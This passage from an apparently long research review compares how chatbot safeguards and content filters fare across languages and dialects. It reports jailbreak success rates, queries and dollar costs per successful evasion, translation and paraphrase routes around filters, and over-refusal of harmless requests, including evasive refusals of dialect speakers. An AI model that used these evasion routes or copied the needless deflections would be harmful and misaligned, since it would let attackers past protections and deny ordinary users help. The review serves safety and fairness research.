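Zhang and colleagues found incomprehension in only about 2% of Grok's replies in low-resource languages, which seems to conflict with these findings. But they counted a reply as incomprehension only if the model failed to understand the language itself, and they counted any engagement with the content as genuine, even if it missed the point. The two studies share only one African language, Kiswahili, which models handle better than most of the others that Akinode and colleagues tested.

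### How well people and machines agree on the grading

Most of these figures come from AI models that grade the replies, and these graders are also less reliable in some languages. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label 1,500 replies in six African languages. Their automated grader matched the speakers' majority label 80% of the time in Kiswahili, 61% in Yorùbá and 57% in Amharic. The speakers found harmful help in 26% of GPT-5.2's replies, while the automated grader found it in 9% across the full tests. The speakers labelled replies to only 50 requests per language, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the automated one may be too low.

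The human labels also show why a success rate can mislead. Models gave harmful help less often in Igbo than in Kiswahili (22% compared with 29%), but they also refused harmful requests less often (27% compared with 62%). About half the Igbo replies were deflections. If a later model understands Igbo better without learning to refuse in it, some of those deflections could become harmful help.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which government institutes from several countries tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They used human labels to measure how often replies were "acceptable", meaning both safe and relevant. Replies in the other languages tended to be acceptable slightly less often than those in English, but the rates were within about 10–15% of the English rate.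 The safeguards were weakest against jailbreak attempts, where only about half the replies in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

Automated and human graders disagreed most often in Japanese, on 18.9% of replies, so grading can be unreliable even in high-resource languages. Often the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the automated grader judged the reply safe because of the warning.

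For Cantonese, the institutes found that roughly as many requests got an acceptable reply only in English as got one only in Cantonese. The two languages therefore had about equal failure rates, even though some requests failed in only one of them. An attacker who could write both languages would succeed more often than one who could write only one.

### From success rates to costs

Recent studies still find several disparities between languages. Some models give more harmful help when a standard request is in an African language, and some attacks work far better in particular languages. Models also deflect both harmful and harmless requests more often in African languages. These findings don't support a fixed ranking of languages by jailbreak difficulty, and none of the studies covers GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5. The studies also mainly test the models' own refusals, and separate filters may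 have different weaknesses.

Nearly all of these studies measure success, not cost. Marx and Dunaiski limited conversations to ten messages but did not report how long the conversations took. Akinode and colleagues do report that they paid people $0.50 per request to correct and adapt machine translations.

To estimate roughly how much the cost of translation could matter, suppose a query costs 1 cent, machine translation of the request and reply adds 4 cents, and a human translator adds another 50 cents. The next table shows the cost of an attempt divided by the success rates that Akinode and colleagues found for the standard requests in English and Yorùbá.

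| Model | Success, English | Success, Yorùbá | Cost per success, English | Yorùbá, fluent speaker | Yorùbá, machine translation | Yorùbá, human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 58% | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 8% | $1.00 | $0.13 | $0.63 | $6.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 10% | 16% | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.31 | $3.44 |

Requests in Yorùbá succeed more often than requests in English for all three models, but they do not always cost less per success. With Grok, an English speaker who relied on machine translation would pay three times as much per success as one who wrote in English. With Claude Haiku 4.5, machine translation would cut the cost by more than four-fifths, while a human translator would nearly double it. A fluent Yorùbá speaker would pay less in Yorùbá than in English for every model, and could still use English whenever that worked better.

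The dollar amounts are only illustrative. Each success rate comes from 100 requests, so GPT-5.2's 1% is a single success. The table also leaves out the attacker's time. The machine-translation column is probably too optimistic, because these rates come from Yorùbá requests that people had corrected.

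## Dialect and stated identity

Dialects can also change how a model or filter treats a message, and people who write in their own dialect don't need a translator. Two 2026 studies of chatbots seem to disagree about the effect, mostly because they compared dialect with different things. Haq and Saldías saw far fewer refusals when the instruction was in dialect, whereas Xu (2026), in *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?*, found that dialect hardly affected whether a jailbreak worked. Older research found that toxicity filters, which score how offensive a text is, flag African American English too often.

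### Stating an identity or writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías took 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia text about gender, race, religion and politics. They asked two small open models, Google's Gemma 3 12B and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 8B, to respond to each opening in one sentence. They wrote each request in six versions. Three described the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. The other three stated no identity and gave the instruction in African American English, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or Standard English. The opening stayed the same in all six.

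Qwen never refused, so the refusal rates in the table come from Gemma alone.

| Group | Identity stated, Standard English | No identity stated, instruction in the group's dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Black / African American English | 28.9% | 5.4% |
| White / Standard English | 20.7% | 4.5% |
| Singaporean / Singlish | 18.8% | 0.8% |

After adjusting for differences between the sentence openings, Haq and Saldías estimate that stating a Black identity rather than a white one raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points. They call the drop in the right-hand column a "dialect jailbreak", and their statistical model predicts almost no refusals for either dialect. But in the raw counts, when no identity was stated, Gemma refused slightly more often in African American English than in Standard English. Most of the drop therefore came from leaving out the identity. Only Singlish drew fewer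 refusals than Standard English, and because each dialect had just one instruction, something else in the wording may explain the difference.

Few of these refusals looked like safety decisions. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, 1,705 were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt. The other 38 openly declined, including 15 replies to prompts with a stated white identity and 7 to prompts with a stated Black identity.

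After an evasion, an honest user has to send an extra message. If that message takes 30 seconds, the added time averages 8.7 seconds per request for users who say they are Black, 6.2 seconds for those who say they are white, and 1.6 seconds for those who state no identity and write in African American English. Some chatbots store what users tell them, and Haq and Saldías warn that a stored identity could lead to the same treatment in every later conversation.

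They also worry that dialect speakers get harsher content. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemma's and Qwen's replies to African American English were 0.006 more negative about their subjects than replies to Standard English, and replies to Singlish were 0.016 more negative. These differences are small, and an automated classifier measured them.

All these refusals were needless, because the requests were harmless, so the study doesn't show that an attacker would pay less in dialect.

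### Harmful requests in Chinese dialects

Xu tested 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test collection, on two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Plain translations into classical Chinese, Shanghainese and Cantonese succeeded at most 8% of the time, compared with at most 6% for Mandarin and at most 2% for the original English.

An automated search that rewrote each request and retried after failures succeeded on 98–100% of requests. It did as well in Mandarin as in the dialects, and a separate test in English also reached 100%, so dialect was neither sufficient nor necessary for a jailbreak.

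The study also counted queries per success, which few studies of dialect or language do. The next table shows the average number of queries to the target model.

| Language of the rewritten request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 2.56 | 3.18 |
| Shanghainese | 3.54 | 2.98 |
| Cantonese | 5.14 | 5.84 |
| Mandarin, separate test | 1.30 | 1.54 |
| English, separate test | 1.24 | 1.52 |

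On GPT-4o, Cantonese took twice as many queries as classical Chinese, although both had a success rate of 100%. English took the fewest, but its separate test used different rewriting methods, so dialect may not account for the whole difference. At 1 cent per query, each success in the table would cost less than 6 cents. The counts leave out calls to the models that rewrote the requests, translated the replies and graded them, which could easily cost more than the queries.

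With only 50 requests, even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 93%. GPT-4o is also much older than GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5, so current models may take many more queries to jailbreak.

The grading is a bigger concern. GPT-4o graded all the replies, including its own. A reply needed 80 of 120 points to count as a success, and 20 of the points depended on keywords. When a second model regraded a sample of 216 replies, the success rate of the searches fell from 100% to 88.8%. Without the keyword points, GPT-4o would have passed about 5% of the sample and the second model about 45%. Half the sample came from searches, so the second model would still count most searches as successful, but GPT-4o would count very few. Each search stopped at the first reply GPT-4o passed, so a stricter grader would also have increased the number of queries.

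The two studies largely agree when we compare dialect with the plain standard language. Gemma refused about as often in African American English as in Standard English, and translation alone into a Chinese dialect rarely got a harmful request through. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar result for Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based creole. In both English and Pidgin, the six models refused 52% of harmful instructions, and 27% succeeded. But the models refused requests for political manipulation less often in Pidgin (32%, compared with 40% in English), so dialect may matter more for some subjects than for others.

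### African American English in toxicity filters

The evidence that toxicity filters treat African American English differently goes back to two studies from 2019. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of labelled tweets and ran them on tweets by users whose vocabulary resembled that of Black or white Americans. One classifier flagged 17.3% of tweets in the Black-aligned group as offensive, compared with 6.5% in the white-aligned group. The gaps usually shrank but did not disappear when they compared only tweets containing the same slur or swear word. These figures are differences in selection rates, so they don't show how many of the flagged tweets were harmless.

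In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for wrongful flags in the same collection, in which annotators had labelled each tweet as offensive, hate speech or neither. Among tweets not labelled offensive, their classifier called 46.3% of those in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in "white-aligned" English.

That comparison is weaker evidence about harmless tweets than it appears, because the tweets without the "offensive" label include hate speech. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) reports that annotators labelled about 4% of the collection's tweets in African American English as hate speech and only about 2% as neither hate speech nor offensive. Going by those labels, a filter should block roughly two-thirds of the tweets on which the 46.3%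 is based.

The classifier passed 7.9% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English. By the annotators' standards, someone who wanted to post abuse would have found it easier to get past the classifier in white-aligned English.

The annotators' standards were part of the problem. In another collection of tweets, they had labelled 84% of those in African American English toxic, compared with 26% of the rest. A filter that copied those labels perfectly would score well on accuracy and reproduce the disparity.

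Sap and colleagues tested how much the labels depended on what annotators knew by asking them whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, annotators answered yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions pointed out the dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race.

They also compared dialect with stated identity. Their classifier gave tweets by people who had reported being Black an average "offensive" probability of 20.0%, compared with 13.5% for people who had reported being white. The gap between the two dialects was much wider, at 38.7% compared with 18.5%. The classifier saw only the text, and many African Americans do not use the dialect in every tweet, or at all.

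Researchers soon found ways to reduce the bias. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) trained a classifier to disregard signs of African American English. This substantially reduced its false flags on the dialect with little loss of accuracy. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested tools in general use, including Google's Perspective and the open-source Detoxify, and still found bias in most of them.

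The most recent replication on tweets, Ghimire's *How AI Fails* (2025), tested a popular open model called toxic-bert on 10,000 tweets in each dialect. The average toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard English, and the model flagged more of the African American English tweets at every threshold between the extremes. Ghimire assumed that all the tweets were harmless, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in content. The model's developers now recommend a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

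### The same text in two dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, controlled for content by having a language model rewrite 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful image requests in five dialects of English. One open filter, NSFW-T, blocked 15.6% of the harmless requests in Standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But it blocked fewer in Jamaican English (8.0%) than in Standard English.

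Unfamiliar spelling alone can't explain the increases. Kim and colleagues added enough typos to the Standard English requests to move their embeddings as far as the dialect had, and the filter's false-flag rate changed by less than half a percentage point. But no native speakers checked the rewritten requests, so the rates may differ for people's own writing.

Adding dialect to the training data nearly removed the gap. When Kim and colleagues retrained the filter on Standard English alone, its false-flag rates in the dialects differed from its Standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When only 1% of the training examples contained dialect, the average difference was 0.1 points. The training and test examples used the same kind of machine-written dialect, so the retrained filter might do worse with real speakers.

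Slurs that a community has reclaimed are harder to handle, because the same word can be friendly or abusive. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. None reliably matched the judgements of annotators from the affected communities, and agreement was worst on the n-word. When one filter, ShieldGemma, was instructed that reclaimed slurs were allowed, its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so the instruction worked partly like a looser threshold.

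### How one dialect can attract both errors

A toxicity filter can flag messages in a dialect too often while a chatbot refuses harmful requests in that dialect too rarely, because the two systems learn to recognise different things. If annotators label a dialect's ordinary words as toxic, a filter trained on those labels will give harmless messages containing those words higher toxicity scores. A chatbot learns to refuse from examples of harmful requests. If most of those examples are in Standard English, the same request in dialect may resemble them less, and the chatbot may answer it.

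Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that filters flag harmless messages and miss harmful ones because they judge a message's wording instead of what it does. If so, making a filter more lenient to spare a dialect's harmless messages would also leave that dialect's speakers less protected from abuse. They tested five open systems in eleven languages and found one system that made both errors most often in the same language. But they acknowledge that most evidence of over-flagging comes from dialects of English, and most evidence of missed harm from low-resource languages.

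Evidence that filters miss more harmful requests in African American English is limited. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation tool caught 26.9% of harmful image requests in the dialect, compared with 30.0% in Standard English. If attempts were independent and each took the same effort, an attacker would need an average of 1.37 attempts per success in dialect instead of 1.43, or about 4% less effort. The dialect also more than doubled the rate of false flags by another filter, NSFW-T, so in this study honest users of NSFW-T lost far more than attackers gained against OpenAI's tool.

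### What honest speakers do when a filter flags them

A speaker whose harmless message is blocked can rewrite it in more standard English. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The edit takes seconds once the writer knows which words triggered the block, but filters seldom show why a message was blocked. The writer also gives up part of their voice. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) points out that African American English often signals a cultural identity.

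Others disguise words that a filter might flag. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes creators who use "algospeak", a coded vocabulary, to get around excessive moderation. Restrictions on their posts can cost them income, because they depend on the platform for an audience. Coded words may confuse some of their audience, and creators have to find new ones if the platform starts to filter the old.

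There seem to be no published measurements of how long this rewording takes. For a rough estimate, suppose it takes 30 seconds to fix a request that NSFW-T has wrongly blocked. The average time lost per harmless request would then be 4.7 seconds in Standard English and 9.7 seconds in African American English. If speakers of African American English took twice as long because they had to work out which ordinary words triggered the filter, they would lose 19.4 seconds per request, about four times the Standard English figure.

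Switching to Standard English would get at least half of the blocked African American English requests past NSFW-T. But the filter also blocks 15.6% of the Standard English versions, and some people will stop trying to get their requests through.

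## Safety classifiers tested for fairness and for ease of evasion

Researchers usually test a filter either for equal treatment of groups or for resistance to evasion. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial moderation services (OpenAI's moderation tool, Google's Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai) for both. Google Cloud's service came closest to equal pass rates, and it was the only one that still flagged most of the same comments after they were paraphrased. It probably did well on both tests because it flagged so many comments to begin with.

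### Parity and paraphrase in four commercial services

Achara and Chhabra measured selection-rate parity in two ways. Demographic parity covers all comments, while conditional statistical parity covers only those that a separate classifier rated negative about the people mentioned. Neither measure takes into account whether a comment is harmful, so a service can score well on both and still misjudge most comments.

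Most of the comments came from Jigsaw, a public collection in which annotators marked which identities each comment mentions. Achara and Chhabra made four sets from it, on gender, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation. In each, they compared comments about a majority group, such as white people, with comments about all other groups combined. They built a fifth set from 1,147 comments posted on left-leaning and right-leaning Reddit forums.

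OpenAI's tool was furthest from parity. Its flag rates differed by 13.2 percentage points on sexual orientation, 7.4 on gender, 5.1 on ethnicity and 3.3 on disability. Among comments that mention both gender and ethnicity, its gap shrank to 3.5 points on gender but rose to 10.4 on ethnicity. The ranking of the services depends partly on the threshold, which Achara and Chhabra set at 0.5. When they raised it to 0.7, Perspective moved closer to parity and Google Cloud's service moved further away.

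To test for evasion, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and cheap language model, to rewrite each comment, without telling it to hide anything. Of the Reddit comments that OpenAI's tool had flagged, 65% passed after one rewrite. Most of the comments that Perspective and Clarifai had flagged also passed.

Some comments passed because the rewrite made them milder. Achara and Chhabra read 100 harmful Reddit comments after rewriting and judged that 16 had become harmless. If 16% of the comments that OpenAI's tool had flagged also became harmless, and the tool passed all of those, about half of the flagged comments still got through with their meaning intact. But some of the originals were merely rude. All four services flagged a comment containing "Are you really that ignorant?" and passed a version with "uninformed" in place of "ignorant". An honest user would welcome such an easy fix,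 so the 65% includes both harmful comments that evaded the filter and wrongly flagged comments that a rewrite fixed.

Achara and Chhabra summarise robustness as the change in the share of all comments flagged. The paraphrase changed that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for OpenAI's tool, depending on the subject, and by 5 to 13 points for Clarifai. Clarifai's share could not fall far because it had flagged a minority of comments to begin with, so the smaller change does not by itself show that Clarifai is much harder to evade.

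These results are limited as a comparison of user groups. Outside the Reddit set, the groups are the people mentioned in the comments, who may not be the people who wrote them. Achara and Chhabra report evasion by subject, not by group, so their figures can't show whether comments about gay people were easier to get past a filter than comments about straight people. They also tested a version of OpenAI's tool that predates the omni-moderation model.

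### A coin toss has perfect parity

Achara and Chhabra included an "always fair" baseline, which labels each comment safe or unsafe at random with equal probability. Google Cloud's service nearly matched this baseline on both fairness measures.

Over many messages, a filter that decides by coin toss passes about half of every group's harmful messages and half of its harmless ones. This satisfies every version of selection-rate parity but protects nobody, because an attacker who keeps resending a blocked message gets it through in two attempts on average, and within five attempts 97% of the time. Even if the filter always gave the same text the same verdict, the attacker could get a new toss by changing one letter.

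Making a random filter stricter doesn't help it distinguish attackers from harmless users. If it blocks 99% of messages at random, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get one through, and so does a nurse with a harmless question. A filter can therefore achieve parity between groups without making the attacker try more times than the nurse.

A real filter can also approach parity by flagging a large share of messages. If it passes at most 5% of each group's messages, the pass rates can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. Google Cloud's service flagged more comments than the other three in Achara and Chhabra's tests, perhaps because it covers a wider range of sensitive topics.

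Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, measured how often this heavy flagging catches harmless content. They tested five commercial services on datasets that were half harmful and half harmless. On Civil Comments, the collection behind the Jigsaw data, Google Cloud's service missed 1.8% of harmful comments but flagged 58.4% of harmless ones. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of harmful comments and flagged 7.5% of harmless ones. On a set of partly machine-written statements, Google Cloud's service flagged 385 of 400 about Jewish people, although only 200 were toxic.

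Hartmann and colleagues also scored how well each service ranked harmful comments above harmless ones, using samples in which half the comments concerned one group. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. On Civil Comments, Google Cloud's service scored 73% for comments about Latino people and 45% for comments about disabled people. This gap was large even though the service had the most equal pass rates in Achara and Chhabra's tests.

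### The same action with the request in another language

When the comments about two groups differ, a gap in flag rates may reflect the comments rather than the filter. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) avoids this problem by varying only the language of the user's request. The study tested 19 filters that supervise AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or banking software. Before each action, the filter processes the user's request, the agent's actions so far and its proposed next action, then allows or blocks that next action.

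Demirkiran and Ernstberger's benchmark, LinguaGuardBench, contains 1,220 recorded actions, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, which follow from 58 user requests. They translated the requests into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else identical, so a change in a filter's verdict can't be due to a difference in the action it is judging.

The change could still be noise, because many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next. As a placebo, Demirkiran and Ernstberger altered only the spacing of the English request. They subtracted the share of verdicts that changed under the placebo from the share that changed under translation. When the request was in French, GLM 5.2, a large general-purpose model, changed 6.2% of its verdicts, and ShieldAgent, a small model trained to judge agents, changed 6.3%. The placebo changed 6.1% of GLM's verdicts but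 only 1.6% of ShieldAgent's. French therefore accounts for about 0.1 percentage points of GLM's changes and 4.7 of ShieldAgent's.

The next table gives results for four of the filters on requests in English and Amharic. The number in some of the names is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Filter | Verdicts changed, beyond placebo | Harmless actions blocked, English | Harmless actions blocked, Amharic | Attacks missed, English | Attacks missed, Amharic |
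|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 2.7 points | 17.2% | 15.8% | 46.0% | 53.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.1 points | 33.8% | 38.8% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| ShieldAgent 7B | 10.3 points | 43.8% | 40.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 points | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Nemotron Nano had the study's largest rise in missed attacks, at 7.4 points, and Nemotron 3.5 had the largest rise in blocked harmless actions, at 5 points. In general, only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters missed significantly more attacks, while open models with 12 to 30 billion tended to block more harmless actions. Frontier models' rates changed by about a point at most, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested two of the three, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM 5.2, only in German, French and Turkish.

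A changed verdict may be better than the old one, so a change is not necessarily a harm. ShieldAgent changed far more verdicts than the other filters in the table, but with Amharic requests it blocked fewer harmless actions and did not miss more attacks.

When a classifier's verdicts get worse in another language, the change still has to be converted into effort. If attempts were independent and took equal effort, an attacker would need an average of 2.2 attempts to get past Nemotron Nano in English and 1.9 in Amharic, or about 14% fewer. An honest user needs the whole task to finish. If Nemotron 3.5 judged each action independently, a harmless five-action task would finish without a block 12.7% of the time in English and 8.6% in Amharic. The filter would be nearly unusable in either language, so the choice of filter matters much more here than the language.

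The attacker and the speaker of the language are also usually different people in this benchmark. The attacks mostly rely on instructions someone has planted in a web page, file or other material the agent reads. A user who asks for a hotel recommendation in Amharic may become the victim of such an attack. A weaker filter in Amharic therefore leaves Amharic speakers less protected, whereas in a jailbreak it would make the model easier for them to misuse.

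The changes also vary from request to request, which averages don't show. The filter TS-Guard blocked 12% of the actions resulting from a request for a hotel in Paris when the request was in English, and 92% when it was in Turkish. With only 58 requests, a few such cases can move a filter's average, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger warn that their margins of error are probably too narrow.

The design may exaggerate some effects. The recorded agents worked in English and often restated the English request in their notes, so the filter's input contained a Turkish request alongside an English version of it. For several filters, including TS-Guard, verdicts changed more often when the notes contained such a restatement. In real use, an agent might restate a Turkish request in Turkish, which would remove the mismatch.

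The language of the user's request didn't affect Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts because the model didn't use the request. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed the request, the verdict stayed the same in all 3,660 comparisons. A filter that works this way also can't use the request to recognise that an odd-looking payment is what the user asked for.

### Equal false flags with unequal protection

In other 2026 work, Sabadin and colleagues varied the language of the message that the filter judges. Native speakers wrote or checked the test posts. The harmless posts resemble hate speech, for example by quoting it to condemn it, and the hateful ones contain no slurs or insults. The table gives false flags and misses for three of the five systems they tested. The Hindi posts are in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is.

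| Language | Keyword list: false flags | Keyword list: misses | Qwen3Guard 8B: false flags | Qwen3Guard 8B: misses | PolyGuard: false flags | PolyGuard: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% | 60.7% | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 30.6% | 83.4% | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 4.3% | 100% | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0% | 100% | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

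Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged between about 20% and 31% of harmless posts in each of the eleven languages, a spread no wider than chance would produce. An audit of harmless posts alone would miss how much more easily hateful posts get past it in some languages than in others. If attempts were independent, getting a hateful post past it would take an average of about 12 attempts in English and 1.3 in romanised Hindi.

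The keyword list flagged no posts in romanised Hindi, harmless or harmful, because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari, the script of formal Hindi. Like the coin toss, it would do well in a fairness audit that checked only one kind of error.

More capable filters did not close the gap. Sabadin and colleagues scored how well each system ranked hateful posts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8B model raised the average score in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. The score rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in romanised Hindi.

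The false-flag rates are far higher than ordinary users would experience because every harmless post was a deliberately hard case. The two learned models in the table screen requests to chatbots and were not built to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells harm detection based on behaviour, the approach their paper favours.

A gap between the best and worst languages can also arise by chance in sampling. Suppose a filter misjudges exactly 10% of messages in each of ten languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a test with 100 messages per language would still show an average gap of 9.2 points between the highest and lowest error rates. With 400 messages per language, the average gap would be 4.6 points.

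Unbalanced training data can make a filter wrongly flag harmless text in languages it was rarely trained on. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open multilingual filter, reports that an early version was trained on harmful examples in many languages but harmless ones only in English. It learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. In response, the developers included both harmful and harmless examples in every language.

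### Filters that disagree about identity groups

If filters disagree about the same text, a person's chance of being blocked depends on which filter a company uses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) is an audit comparing seven systems on sentences from the Common Crawl web archive. Four are filters that developers use to remove unwanted text from training data, and three are guardrails, which check messages while a model is in use.

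They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between guardrails. Kappa is 0 when two systems agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.60, while Meta's Llama Guard had a kappa of only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard.

The systems' flagging rates differed most for some identity groups. Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, while one training-data filter flagged 0.4% of the sentences that mention Central Americans. Llama Guard also flagged 38.1% of sentences that mention transgender people and 21.5% of those that mention cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged 3.5% and 5.7% respectively, the opposite pattern, because it contains no terms aimed at transgender people.

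Stranisci and colleagues calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one training-data filter had already flagged, so the rates don't apply to ordinary text about the groups. Each guardrail flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that no training-data filter had flagged. A list of sexual terms matched 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of those sentences may come from pornographic or escort sites. If so, some of the difference between regions reflects the sentences' other content rather than the group they mention.

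Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the training-data filters flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these percentages don't show how often the systems wrongly flag sentences in general use. The students agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46.

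A wrongful flag by a training-data filter has no evasion cost in the usual sense, because the filter acts before anyone uses the model, and a writer whose page it removes gets no notice and no chance to rewrite it.

### Evasion costs by group remain unmeasured

No published study seems to have measured how much more money or effort one group needs than another to get past a safety filter, though researchers have measured the separate parts. *HateBench* (2025), a test of hate-speech detectors, reports that most automated attacks needed more than 100 queries to disguise one hateful text. At the prices Hartmann and colleagues list, sending a 100-character text 100 times would cost 5 cents with Google Cloud's service, 1 cent with Amazon's and nothing with OpenAI's. The main obstacle would be the skill needed to write or find the attack software, and groups are more likely to differ in that skill.

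Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, come closest to a breakdown by group. They attacked small toxicity classifiers by swapping words, with full access to the models' internals, and then switched off the parts of each model that the attack exploited. For one classifier, this repair restored correct verdicts on 49.7% of the attacked comments about Black people and 57.5% of those about white people. The figure was 90% or more for some smaller groups, but each of those groups had fewer than 30 comments.

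Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that some groups are more vulnerable to attack, but their comparison includes only comments on which the attack had already succeeded. The percentages therefore measure how well the repair worked, not how hard the attack was. Many of the attacks were also not evasion. In the main test of that classifier, the attack reversed 5,026 verdicts, but only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of the reversals must have made a harmless comment look toxic.

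Tests of newer filters measure how attacks affect them, but not how hard evasion is for each user group. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten filters on 1,445 prompts. The most accurate filter, Qwen3Guard 8B, judged 91% of prompts from public test collections correctly but only 33.8% of new ones. The public prompts may have been in its training data, so a group that seems well protected in a public test may be easy to attack with new wording.

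*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that covers 13 language settings and includes harmful requests with added text that software had tuned to get past filters. The attacks are fixed in advance, so when a filter misses one, the result doesn't show how many attempts a person would have needed. Zhao and colleagues based each language's requests on the laws of places where people speak it. This makes the requests more realistic, but a difference between the French and Korean results could come from the laws as easily as from the language.

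To measure evasion effort directly, researchers would give every group the same attack and the same query budget, as He and colleagues did when they compared attacks, and count the attempts each message needed. They would need both harmful and harmless messages from members of each group to separate the effort of attackers from that of honest users. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that detecting a 5-point difference in error rates takes about 800 messages per language for each kind of message. Testing both kinds in five languages would therefore take about 8,000 messages, each of which might need dozens of attempts.

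## What to equalise instead: attackers who switch routes, price floors and cost constraints

Keswani and Celis address unequal evasion costs by constraining those costs directly when they train a classifier. Their method assumes that people stay in the group they started in, but an attacker can write in another language or open an account with another company. The attacker's cost therefore depends on the easiest available route, which may stay easy even after a company has equalised the groups' average costs.

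### The cheapest way in sets the price

Call each way of reaching a model a route. A route has an entry cost, such as the price of a translation, and an evasion cost, the cost of getting past the filter on that route. An attacker who knows these costs pays

the smallest value of (entry cost + evasion cost) over all available routes.

Suppose evading a filter costs $200 in English and $60 in isiZulu, and translation adds $30 for someone who doesn't speak isiZulu. An English speaker pays $90 by translating, and an isiZulu speaker pays $60. The table shows how three changes to the filter would affect what each pays.

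| Change | Evasion cost, English | Evasion cost, isiZulu | English speaker pays | isiZulu speaker pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| Raise English to $300 | $300 | $60 | $90 | $60 |
| Raise isiZulu to $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Lower English to $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

Strengthening the isiZulu filter and weakening the English filter both close the gap, but only strengthening the isiZulu filter protects anyone. Strengthening the English filter alone achieves nothing, because neither attacker was using English.

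Testing the two languages separately would show a gap of $140, although the attackers' prices differ by only $30. If two attackers can both use every route, their prices can't differ by more than the largest difference in their entry costs. Machine translation cost only a few cents per request when Yong and colleagues used it in 2023, so attackers who speak different languages may already face similar prices, set by the most weakly defended language. A company should therefore target the lowest price rather than the gap between groups of attackers.

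A price floor is a minimum evasion cost on every route. If every route costs at least $200 to evade, every attacker pays at least $200, since entry costs can only add to that. If one route costs less, anyone who can enter it for free can get in for less than $200. The price of translation can't count towards the floor, because isiZulu speakers don't pay it and could sell a working jailbreak to people who would otherwise have to.

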